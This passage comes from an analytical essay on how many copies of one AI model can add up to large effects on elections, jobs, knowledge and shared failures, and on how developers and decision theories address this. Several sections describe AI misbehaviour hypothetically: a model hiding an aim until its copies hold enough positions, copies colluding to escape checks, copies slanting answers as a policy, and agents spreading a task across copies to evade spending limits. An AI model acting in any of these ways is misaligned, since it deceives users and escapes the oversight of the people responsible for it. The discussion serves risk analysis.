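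A market can also look less concentrated than it is. If the 100 assistants are apps that different companies have built on one developer's model, they may all lean the same way because they share the same weights. A court faced this problem in a 2001 judgment on BAILII, where it considered when to treat a small brewery's contracts as part of the networks of larger national breweries. A regulator who counted each app separately would not hold the developer responsible, even though its model influenced all 10,000 votes.

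Counting every small effect would also have drawbacks. When the Supreme Court refused to let the radio speech invalidate the farmers' vote, it warned that doing so would create new dangers for officials whenever they spoke to the public. A developer liable for every shift in votes, including shifts caused by accurate information, would have a strong reason to make its assistant refuse all questions about elections, even about where to vote.

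Exempting small contributions reduces these costs, but it matters how a regulator defines "small". Suppose the regulator exempts any lean below half a percentage point per conversation. The assistant in the ballot example would be exempt even though it moves 10,000 votes, while an app with a two-point lean and 1,000 users would be regulated even though it moves only 20. The wheat law and the brewery test avoided this mistake by basing their exemptions on the size of the farm and the number of tied pubs. To do the same for an AI model, a regulator would have to multiply the lean by the number of people who receive it.

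## Whether the combined effect could amount to a catastrophe

Researchers who study the worst risks from AI are mainly concerned with harm that people could never undo. If 10,000 extra votes pass a bad law, by contrast, its opponents can still campaign to repeal it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses "existential" for human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. People might live through such a decline in comfort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to regain it.

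Small influences could lead to a catastrophe in at least three ways. Many mild effects could gradually weaken people's judgment or control. Models could learn from people whom earlier models had influenced, so errors would reinforce themselves. Or copies that had done little harm in millions of minor roles could all change their behavior at once.

### Slow drift

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, a single abrupt event causes it, such as a superintelligent AI taking the resources that people need to live. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed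 before 2025, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with trusted news and stable markets might have recovered from the attack.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slide that needs no trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

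1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work, and companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't.
2. Workers lose their pay, and with it their influence as customers and their power to strike.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to citizens, as already happens in some states that live on oil revenue.
4. AI replaces police officers and soldiers, who could have refused to carry out an order.
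5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

Remedies can also backfire. For example, if the state shares AI profits with people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require the AI systems to be copies of one model. A thousand unrelated models would have the same effect if they were all cheaper than workers, because competition would push every company to use them. Copying does matter, since a company can duplicate a trained AI for the cost of computing power while a human expert takes years to train, but the copies don't have to give similar answers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of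 many agents. It is therefore a poor example of one AI's power, and no developer could stop it by removing every bias from its own model.

Some routes to catastrophe would be more dangerous if many systems used the same model. In one of the mechanisms Kasirzadeh describes, a software bug in an AI model causes failures in the systems that depend on it, so more systems fail if more of them use that model. Similarly, if a police force were made up of copies of one model, they might all obey or all refuse an order, whereas human officers would probably be divided.

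Sharma and colleagues suggest how conversations with individual users could contribute. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If the assistants shift the values expressed in the teams' work, and the teams win anyway because they are more efficient, important work could drift away from human values while people still take part in it, so it would matter if the assistants all leaned the same way.

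People might also stop producing the knowledge that both they and AI rely on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which people who work something out learn from it themselves and also add a little to general knowledge. AI advice gives people an answer without adding to general knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people respond by making much less effort, general knowledge eventually vanishes, so beyond some point more accurate AI can leave people worse off. But *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse depends on people reducing their effort in this way, and is unlikely where curiosity, professional norms or institutional duties keep them working things out for themselves.

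### Feedback between people and models

A model can influence later models through the text that developers train them on. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, and this material ended up in training data. The harm was small, but the behavior apparently spread to other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behavior in Llama 3.1, for example.

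Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study this kind of loop mathematically. In their model, everyone starts with a private estimate of an unknown number, such as what a ballot measure would cost. The estimates are right on average and equally reliable, so the best available answer is their simple average. In each round, each person adopts a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. They eventually agree, but their shared answer gives too much weight to people with many listeners.

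The researchers then add an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs and gives everyone the same answer:

New answer = k × previous answer + (1 − k) × weighted average of current beliefs.

People mix the AI's answer into their own beliefs, and the AI learns from those beliefs in the next round. The AI keeps a share k of its previous answer, where k is between 0 and 1, so a low k means fast updating. The training weights determine how much each person's belief counts in the average.

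The main result is about a society with a majority and a minority whose members listen mostly to their own group. Developers don't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that bring the final belief closer to the simple average throughout a range of such conditions. They prove that a range of weights passes this test when k is above a threshold, but essentially none do when k is below it and the AI updates quickly.

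Their formula for the final belief shows what can go wrong. Suppose the majority is two thirds of the population, any two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they belong to the same group, and the training weights match the groups' sizes. In a simple average, the majority's initial estimates would have 67% of the influence. Without AI, they have 76%. With AI, their share depends on who relies on it and how fast it updates:

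| Weight people give the AI's answer | Majority's influence, fast updating (k = 0.1) | Majority's influence, slow updating (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in both groups | 72% | 69% |
| 5% in the majority, 80% in the minority | 79% | 72% |

When both groups rely on the AI equally, even fast updating brings the majority's influence closer to 67%. But when mainly the minority relies on it, the same AI raises the majority's influence to 79%, which is worse than having no AI. Minority members pick up the majority's views from the AI, and in the next round those views enter the training data as the minority's own. Slow updating helps in both cases, because the AI's answer stays closer to what people believed before they influenced one another.

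Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one general AI with several specialized ones, each of which learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic. The specialized AIs make beliefs more accurate on every topic than they would be without AI. Replacing them with one general AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. So a single shared system can do damage that several separate ones would avoid. However, the comparison favors the specialized AIs because it assumes that their developers know which group is informed, and it doesn't let the general AI use different weights for different topics.

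Nobody in this model receives new evidence after the start, whereas real voters eventually find out what a measure costs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show that new evidence may not be enough. In their model, people keep observing the world, but they treat the AI's answers as independent evidence even though those answers already reflect their own beliefs. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if

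number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting another's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, a false belief is certain if the weight users give the AI and the weight it gives each of them both exceed 0.1. With a billion users, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group. If the AI gave each user a weight of one divided by the number of users, the number of users would cancel out. A false belief would then be certain only if users trusted the AI more than themselves.

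Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered ChatGPT's models. By their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward at each of three switches to a new model version. Other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches, and among users of GPT-3.5 the variety of these ideas rose over the year. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and don't know what caused the downturns. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean that users hold false beliefs.

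### Unused capacity

The effects copies have had so far are a poor guide to what they could do if they all changed their behavior together. Suppose 10,000 pharmacies each use a copy of one model to reorder medicines, and each copy fails to place its orders on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about ten pharmacies miss their orders on a typical day, and their customers can go to another pharmacy. More than 30 would almost never fail on the same day. If all the copies instead fail together on one day in 1,000, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 10,000 pharmacies miss their orders at once, and customers may not find their medicines at another one.

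A good record would be little reassurance. There is a 69% chance that a year would pass without a shared failure, and by then the copies would have completed a combined 3.65 million days of work without an error. If failures could only affect one copy at a time, we could conclude with 95% confidence that they occurred on fewer than one in a million of those working days. But the record covers only 365 days on which a shared failure could have happened. At the same level of confidence, we could rule out only shared failures more frequent than about one day in 120.

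Such a failure could come from a flaw in the weights that stays hidden until the same unusual event, such as a sudden shortage, reaches every copy. An update could also introduce a fault into all the copies overnight. Or the model might have a hidden aim and behave well until its copies held enough positions to achieve it. A clean record would then be almost no evidence of safety, because good behavior would be part of the plan. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning could produce patterns that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

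The harm the copies could do together depends on what they have the power to do. Copies that only suggest recipes couldn't do much harm even if they all changed at once. Even in the pharmacy example, people could phone in the orders, so a bad day would not be a permanent catastrophe. But slow drift could make recovery harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does. After ten years of automatic ordering, a pharmacy might have nobody who knew whom to phone. A failure shared by the copies could then be the trigger in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario.

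### The importance of AI character

Copies that act alike could also prevent a catastrophe. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, recall the Soviet coup attempt of 1991, which collapsed after special forces commanders refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was sheltering. They expect AI to make similarly important decisions, so its character, meaning the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant choices, will matter a great deal. In one of their examples, a general planning a coup tells an AI to make a new regiment loyal only to him. An AI that follows any instruction its rules don't forbid obeys, while one with a different character refuses and reports him.

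MacAskill and Davidson think an AI's character also matters in common situations with lower stakes, such as when a user asks how to vote. A modest effect in each conversation could add up to an enormous one across hundreds of millions of conversations.

A serious objection is that competition and human choices leave little room for an AI's character to matter. Companies have to satisfy customers, the public and sometimes the military, which may limit how much their AIs' characters can vary. Users who know what they want can ignore the AI's advice or change its instructions. An AI might slightly influence how much computing power a company devotes to safety research, but executives will make the decision, and market forces will affect it far more than the AI does.

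MacAskill and Davidson give four replies. First, these pressures leave companies some freedom, because the leading assistants already differ in character, there may be only a few leading companies, and people often ask for help without a fixed goal. Second, some changes could bring large benefits at almost no cost to a company, especially in rare situations such as a constitutional crisis. Third, early choices may last, since people who get used to AI that helps with anything legal may come to expect it. Fourth, governments will eventually make demands about how powerful AI behaves, and agreeing on these in advance could avoid a chaotic struggle later.

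The reply about rare situations applies especially to unused capacity. Competition is unlikely to remove a dangerous disposition that appears only in a crisis, because customers can't reward or punish an AI for how it behaves in a crisis that hasn't happened. The argument about everyday conversations is weaker, because MacAskill and Davidson don't estimate how large the total effect would be, and saturation, replacement and opposing leans could make it much smaller.

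### What could keep the total small

Saturation limits persuasion, but it offers less protection against job losses. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, these continue until workers' share of the economy approaches zero.

Rival models help most against unused capacity. If five unrelated models each served a fifth of the pharmacies, a fault in one would stop orders at 2,000 pharmacies instead of 10,000. Rivals can also offset one another's political leans, but not the loss of jobs when they replace workers, which competition between them may speed up. Rivals protect less against feedback if they all learn from the same text, as the case of Sydney suggests.

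Institutions can adapt, too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People form opinions about new technology, organize, and resist when they feel pushed. Jedlička borrows the image of technology as an open door that people can still choose not to walk through. The criticism is persuasive for the early stages of slow drift. If millions of voters lost their incomes while elections still worked, at least one party would very likely campaign on the issue.

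Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and taxes on AI revenue as proposals rather than as reactions they expect. They warn that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people have the least influence. In Jedlička's view, the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke major social conflict before the technology arrives.

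Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 showed. But connections also spread help, and the pandemic did not cause an irreversible collapse.

Developers can correct errors that people notice. When an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users, the company withdrew it within days because the flattery was obvious. But economic growth could hide a gradual loss of human influence. If everyone shared a false belief, nobody would have a reason to complain about it, and an AI with a hidden aim may make no errors until it is too late to correct it.

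These arguments describe how a catastrophe could happen but don't establish how likely one is. A slight political lean seems unlikely to cause one by itself, because elections recur and auditors can find the lean in the model's answers. A more plausible danger is that people will depend on copies to do jobs that people can no longer take back.

### Whether copies can check one another

If one copy went wrong, the others might stop it. *“Redundant” AI alignment* models this with AIs that each have some capability and some chance of going out of control. When one does, the others can shut it down if their combined strength exceeds its capability. Adding more AIs usually makes escape very unlikely if they cooperate perfectly, but it doesn't help if they can't cooperate at all, because the most capable AI can then always escape.

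The model divides the total capability of M cooperating AIs by M^c, where c runs from 0 for perfect cooperation to 1 for no benefit from cooperating. It then multiplies the result by a factor a, which is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching. Nobody knows the true values, so the calculation uses a range, with an average 5% chance that any one AI goes out of control. While the AIs have similar capabilities, the risk of catastrophe is probably no more than 15% with ten AIs and 1% with 200. Once repeated improvements have put some AIs far ahead of others, a risk above 10% is still quite likely even with 200.

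Copies of one AI have an advantage here because they are about equally capable and none is likely to get far ahead. If c is 0.5 and a is 0.37, for example, eight copies are enough to stop a ninth. However, the mathematical model does not cover what happens if several AIs hide their intentions and then work together, which is the main worry with copies.

A fault that turns one copy against its users may do the same to every copy. If there is a 5% chance that the copies go wrong, and they always do so together, then 200 copies are no safer than one. If shared causes account for only a tenth of that risk, and the rest comes from causes that affect one copy at a time, such as a misleading document, then adding copies could reduce the risk to about 0.5%, but no further. Reducing it below that would require guards that don't share the fault. A model from another company may share it, since different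 models often make the same mistakes.

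## How a single copy, and its developer, should decide

When a voter asks a copy about the ballot measure, the copy has to answer without seeing the other 9,999,999 conversations. It could count only what its own answer causes, about a thousandth of a vote. It could treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copies are choosing. Or it could look for the best *response policy*, a rule that fixes what every copy does in this kind of situation. These methods correspond roughly to three decision theories, and a game between two copies shows how they differ.

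### Two copies and one well

Two farms draw water from the same well, and each farmer lets a copy of the same model control the pump. The copies can't communicate, and each aims only to maximize its own farm's profit. The table gives the first farm's profit and then the second's, in thousands of dollars.

| | Second copy pumps normally | Second copy pumps extra |
|---|---|---|
| First copy pumps normally | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
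| First copy pumps extra | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Under *causal decision theory*, the first copy compares the effects of each possible act. It can't affect what the second copy does, so it takes that choice as given. If the second copy pumps normally, pumping extra earns the first farm 5 instead of 3. If the second copy pumps extra, pumping extra earns the first farm 1 instead of 0. Pumping extra is better in both cases, so both copies do it and each farm earns 1.

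*Evidential decision theory* compares how well things are likely to go, given each choice. If the second copy does the same as the first with probability q, pumping normally earns an average of 3q thousand dollars, and pumping extra earns 5(1 − q) + q, or 5 − 4q. Pumping normally is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, it earns $2,700 on average and pumping extra earns $1,400. But a copy needs some evidence about q, and copies that agree on one question may not agree on another. The 40 copies of Claude that all named October when asked for a month split between K and M when asked for a letter.

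*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the result of a calculation that may run in several places. If both copies run the same calculation on the same information, they get the same result, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each or 1 each. A copy should therefore pump normally.

Douglas Hofstadter proposed something similar for people in 1983, called *superrationality*. If every player is rational and knows that the others are too, they should all reach the same answer, so each can ignore the outcomes in which they act differently. Hofstadter tested this on 20 acquaintances, using the payoffs above in dollars. Each made one choice, which applied to all 19 others. Fourteen made the selfish choice and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. People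 evidently reason too differently for superrationality to be safe, but copies with the same weights fit its assumption much better.

Two copies can run the same calculation and still act differently, because they choose words randomly. They share a probability r of pumping normally more reliably than they share an action. The average profit is then 1 + 3r − r², which rises until r reaches 1, so the best shared policy is still to pump normally every time.

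Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when a choice is a sign of something it doesn't influence. For example, assistants mention storm warnings mostly in places where a storm is coming, and fewer people vote in those places. A crude evidential reasoner might leave out the warning because silence goes with higher turnout. Defenders of evidential theory reply that a copy that already knows about the storm learns nothing more about turnout from its own answer. Functional decision theory avoids the problem more directly, since the weather doesn't depend on the copy's calculation. It is the better guide for copies because it counts the choices that would change along with this one and ignores correlations the choice doesn't influence.

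### A calculation with benefits as well as harms

If the same reasoning settles 40% of the ten million conversations about the ballot measure, a copy that treats its choice as a policy is deciding how to respond to four million voters, which affects an expected 4,000 votes. That scale doesn't necessarily make refusing more attractive, because refusing would also deprive four million people of help.

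Askell and colleagues discuss a question about which common household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. In a calculation with invented numbers, a million people ask, and one in 1,000 of them wants to hurt somebody. Because the information is easy to find elsewhere, the answer leads to an attack by only one in 10,000 of those who do, an average of 0.1 attacks. Among everyone else, one person in 50,000 avoids an accident because of the answer, which prevents about 20 accidents.

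If every copy refused, this would prevent a tenth of an attack on average and allow 20 more accidents. With a hundred million users, refusing would prevent ten attacks and allow 2,000 accidents. Refusing allows about 200 accidents for each attack it prevents, however many people ask.

By contrast, a copy should refuse a request for help with making a deadly virus. Suppose that one user in a million intends to release it, that the help would give this user a 1% chance of killing a million people, and that everyone else would save an hour of reading. Across a million users, helping would cause an expected 10,000 deaths and save about 114 years of reading time. In a single conversation, it would cause an expected 0.01 deaths and save about an hour. Both calculations favor refusing, but considering all million users guards against a likely mistake, because a copy talking with one polite user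 may treat a one in a million chance as zero.

The number of copies changes what each one should do when their effects interact. Suppose 10,000 drivers ask copies of one assistant whether to leave a busy main road for a side street. The street saves each driver ten minutes if it is almost empty, but every 500 cars on it reduce that saving by a minute. The main road stays equally slow however many drivers leave it. A copy that counts only its own user's time would recommend the street whenever fewer than 5,000 others are taking it, but once 5,000 drivers take it, nobody saves any time. If all 10,000 take it, each loses ten minutes. The best policy sends 2,500 drivers down the street, and they save five minutes each. The copies can come close to this without communicating if each uses its own random number to recommend the street with a probability of one quarter.

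### Anthropic's instructions to Claude

Anthropic asks Claude to reason partly in this way. In the company's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues write that many people with different intentions send Claude messages, so its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices." They recommend that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

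Most people who ask which chemicals are dangerous together are probably curious or want to stay safe, so Claude can tell them. It should be more hesitant when someone asks for detailed steps for making dangerous gases at home, even if the steps are available elsewhere. Claude should decline some very dangerous tasks even if only one user in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can do other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the other users benefit a lot. Considering everyone who might send a message can also help Claude word a refusal so that it doesn't accuse anyone when nearly all of them are innocent. This approach may also help Claude notice a user who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

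Two other parts of the constitution keep this from becoming a general argument for refusing. Claude should never assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. It also doesn't have to be the last line of defense, because Anthropic and the businesses that use Claude can have their own safeguards.

Imagining 1,000 users works well when the danger comes from a few of them, but less well for the ballot example, where the danger comes from the answer. Among 1,000 voters, the lean changes one vote on average, which looks harmless. Askell and colleagues address this problem separately, by warning about the outsized effect of nudging. They still allow Claude to share its views and say that something is false, but it should favor ways of answering that help people weigh the evidence, and avoid making everyone's views more alike. On political subjects, its default is to give balanced information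 and not volunteer opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public would. Businesses can change some of these defaults, for example in an app where students practice one-sided debating.

The constitution also notes that people trying to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along with them, and that AI could do the work instead. Askell and colleagues therefore want Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts have required, and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Thompson used the same image for the difficulty of assigning blame among many officials, but here it means that each participant has a chance to stop the attempt. Policy reasoning strengthens the case for refusing. A copy can't easily excuse itself by saying that another copy would do the job, because the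 other copy would probably be weighing the same excuse.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT, as the document now calls the model, can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

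Taking sides on request could move many votes, even if few people ask. If 1% of the ten million voters ask GPT which side it favors, that is 100,000 people. If GPT always picks yes and 5% of them switch from no to yes, 5,000 votes change. That is half as many as in the ballot example, from a hundredth of the conversations. But these voters know they have received an opinion and can discount it.

Anthropic's exercise starts with everyone who might send a message, while the new OpenAI passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* are mainly about the person in the conversation. Under these passages, GPT should point out consequences the user may have overlooked and give them a chance to think again, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. If a copy predicted, perhaps correctly, that a voter would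 support the ballot measure after a week of study, it could offer the voter the relevant arguments but couldn't slant its answer towards yes. Mowshowitz sees the Model Spec as a set of rules for action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character.

An accidental lean would presumably fall under failures that originate with GPT, one of the new document's three sources of risk. The 2025 version listed misaligned goals and execution errors separately. In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz would keep the two categories separate. That makes sense for a political lean, because a copy that wants yes to win may push harder when the polls are close, while a lean that is only a habit stays the same whatever the polls show.

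### Whether a copy may think for all the others

A copy that reasons about policies may start to think it is in charge of them. Suppose it is convinced the ballot measure would save 100 lives. With the 6-point uncertainty of real elections, slanting one answer would save an expected 0.00000007 lives, too few to justify misleading anyone. If all the copies slant their answers, they have a 0.7% chance of changing the result, for an expected 0.7 lives saved. The slant looks ten million times as valuable to a copy that reasons about policies, so this reasoning can tempt a copy to steer people as well as restrain it.

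Slanting the answer is much less tempting once the policy is described more fully. The copy is choosing a rule such as "slant the answer whenever you are convinced that one side is better," which would apply to every measure, and also to convictions that come from a flaw in training. If such a conviction is wrong, all the copies are wrong at once. People would also trust the assistant less once they learned of the rule. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that because Claude talks with so many people, a lie that seems justified in one conversation can badly damage trust in later ones.

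A copy may overestimate how many other copies share its reasons, especially when those reasons depend on something unusual about one user, and there may be nobody to check its estimate. A user could also exploit this way of reasoning by writing that ten million copies are reading the same message and must all act now. The copy can't verify this, and if the message appears in only one conversation, a policy for answering it affects only that conversation.

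A copy should also consider whom it works for. Under the best policy in the traffic example, three quarters of the drivers stay on the slow road, although any one of them would have saved about five minutes on the side street. A driver who asked for the fastest route might reasonably feel cheated. The copy could avoid deceiving anyone by explaining that it is spreading the traffic, but some drivers would then take the side street anyway. A city government has the authority to make drivers share a road, but a copy helping one driver doesn't clearly have that authority unless the driver agreed to a service that spreads traffic.

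A reasonable compromise is to let a copy use policy reasoning to change or withhold its own answer, or to raise a concern with people, but not to justify steering them. Askell and colleagues take a similar position on what Claude should do if it finds signs of a massive fraud during a task. They want it to lean strongly towards conventional behavior, because it may lack context, someone may be deceiving it, and other copies may repeat its mistake. They consider raising concerns or declining to continue generally better than drastic action. Under this rule, a copy that is right about a fraud may do too little to stop it.

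### Why a limit on each copy fails

A simpler safeguard, capping the influence of each copy, would require a very low cap if many copies lean the same way. To keep the total influence of N copies within a budget of E votes, each copy could move only E/N votes. With a budget of 100 votes and ten million copies, the cap would be 0.00001 votes per conversation, a hundredth of the lean in the ballot example.

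The right limit also depends on how the copies' effects are correlated. If each copy's effect is independent and equally likely to help either side, the typical total grows only with √N, where N is the number of copies. Each copy could then typically move 0.03 votes without exceeding the budget. At a correlation of 0.01, the variance formula gives a limit of 0.0001 votes per copy. A copy usually doesn't know the number of copies or the correlation. If the assistant gains users, the limit falls even if each conversation stays the same.

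Such a strict limit would also rule out ordinary help. If learning the true cost of the measure changes one vote in 100, an accurate answer has 1,000 times the effect that a limit of 0.00001 allows. A useful limit would have to apply only to the slant, added up across all the answers.

Agents could get around individual limits by sharing a task. If each copy may spend $500, an agent could start 20 copies and spend $10,000. Mowshowitz notes that the new Model Spec forbids GPT from evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action. But the new version also now lets users override the rule about controlling side effects. A user can reasonably accept a side effect on their own files, but it is less clear how a million users could each accept a small side effect on somebody else.

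Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein studied limits of this kind in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They proposed that an AI should maximize

u − μR,

where u measures success at its task, R measures how much it has changed the world compared with a world in which nobody switched it on, and μ sets the size of the penalty. In the ballot example, the result depends on what "it" refers to. If the comparison removes one copy and leaves the other 9,999,999 running, R is almost zero for every copy, and the penalty does nothing about their common lean.

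Armstrong and Levinstein considered AIs that act together, but as a way to achieve a large effect on purpose. In their example, people need two coordinates to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, and two AIs each supply one. Each AI assumes that the other's message won't get through, so the laser will miss and its own answer will have little impact. Both therefore give the correct coordinate, and the laser destroys the asteroid. The danger of this design is that an AI could take a step that is harmless if its assumption is true but disastrous if it is false.

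The copies in the ballot example do something similar by accident, because each can correctly judge that its own effect is tiny. R would include the 10,000 votes if it were measured against a world with no copies at all. But a copy that counts only what it causes would still find that changing its own answer hardly reduces R. The penalty works much better if it applies to a choice made for all the copies, such as the developer's choice of weights.

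### AI that acts for people other than the user

Small influences can also do good, and a developer may want more of them. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* follows up MacAskill and Davidson's argument about AI character by arguing for *proactive prosocial drives*. These are tendencies to help people other than the user without being asked, even if this leaves the user slightly worse off. For example, an AI that helps to plan a housing development might point out the risk of flooding and suggest better drainage. An AI that helps with a will might mention that the user could leave money to charity.

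Most of the benefit of an AI mentioning charity to people writing wills would come from repetition. If it did so with ten million people, and 1% of them each left $5,000 as a result, charities would receive $500 million. But if all the copies suggested the same three charities, the developer would have directed much of that money, whether or not it meant to.

The main objection to prosocial drives is that a company could use them to impose its own values on everyone or, worse, to steer public opinion about how governments should regulate it. Forethought proposes two remedies. First, companies should choose only uncontroversial drives, which rules out steering people towards either side on abortion. One way to identify such drives is to ask how all users would want the model to behave in everybody's conversations, not only their own. Second, companies should publish the drives and make it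 possible to verify that the model has no others.

The flood warning passes this test easily, because hardly anyone wants to live in a house that floods, and the planner can reject the advice. The charity suggestion passes less clearly, because money for a charity usually comes out of someone's inheritance. The company would also decide which cases count as uncontroversial, and a survey of users would leave out other people the model affects. The argument is therefore strongest for pointing out overlooked risks and much weaker for anything that moves money or votes from one group to another.

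Copies with a shared aim of improving society might also work together to take control of it. To reduce this risk, Forethought recommends simple habits that apply only in certain situations, such as warning users when the stakes are high. Copies in different situations would have different drives and less reason to collude. The habits should also rank below honesty and human control. People and separate AI systems would do the long-term reasoning about which habits benefit society, and developers would train the results into the model. A copy would then not have to work out the best policy for ten million conversations by itself, but the developer would have even more influence over them.

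Prosocial drives could also make a dangerous AI harder to recognize. If an AI kept nudging officials towards deploying more powerful AI, investigators might not know whether it was seeking power or sincerely trying to help. One of Forethought's remedies is a rule that an AI must not influence a decision without openly stating and explaining its opinion. The rule would help in the ballot example too, provided the copy knew it had an opinion.

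### What developers can do

Developers can train a model to be reticent about contested questions, as both companies do to some extent. Reticence removes stated opinions from most conversations but may leave a slant in the order or wording of the arguments. Somebody also has to decide which questions are contested. If a model presents the measure's official cost as one side's opinion, it helps the side that would rather not discuss the cost, and every copy helps that side in the same way. Askell and colleagues reject deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy.

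Developers can also have the copies vary which side they present first. If each side came first half of the time, and the order had caused 60% of the lean, the expected total would fall from 10,000 votes to 4,000. The remaining 4,000 would come from warmer wording, which changing the order doesn't affect.

A developer could go further and have each copy lean 0.1 points towards a randomly chosen side. The leans would nearly cancel out, typically leaving a net shift of about three votes among ten million people. That should satisfy anyone who cares only about the total, but every voter would still get a slanted answer, and the slant would now be deliberate. Most voters probably wouldn't be satisfied with that, and the constitution's ban on creating false impressions through selective emphasis seems to forbid it. Varying the order is better because it doesn't require any answer to be less fair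 than it could be.

Whether people rely on several AI providers is mostly up to customers and regulators, although a developer can make it easier for users to leave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents widely available AI as the alternative to AI that a few people control. Wider access spreads the benefits, but if everyone uses the same model, any bias in that model also has more influence. Unrelated models would offset each other's biases better.

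Having more providers also raises the chance of a disaster that a single careless company could cause. If each of ten companies has an independent 2% chance per year of releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the chance of at least one such release is 18% per year. So variety among models is useful for political answers but risky for requests that every model ought to refuse.

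Auditing all the answers together can reveal problems that no single conversation would. In its study of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that about 0.002%, or roughly five, broke its rules on election integrity. Such an audit shows what people ask for, but doesn't by itself measure whether the answers favor one side. To measure that, a developer can ask the same question many times. About 20,000 answers are enough to reliably detect that a model puts the yes side first 51% of the time instead of 50%.

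The harder part is agreeing on what a fair answer looks like. A true fact about a tax may favor one side, and auditors would make the answers worse by removing it for balance. Auditors can test answers against published rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Developers also need to test the products that other businesses build on their models.

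Finally, developers can release updates in stages. If a new version has a 0.1-point lean and goes to 1% of the ten million voters first, it moves an expected 100 votes before the developer decides whether to release it to everyone. The developer could not detect the lean from the votes of those 100,000 people, so it has to use the trial period to test the new version's answers. Stages also limit the damage from sudden failures. In the pharmacy example, a faulty update would stop orders at 100 pharmacies instead of 10,000 if the fault showed up during the trial.

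Delaying a repair, however, leaves the old fault in place. If a developer finds the lean shortly before the vote and sends the corrected version to only 1% of voters, the old version still moves an expected 9,900 votes. Similarly, a rule against changing models just before an election would stop a company from adding a lean at the last minute, but also from removing one it had just found.
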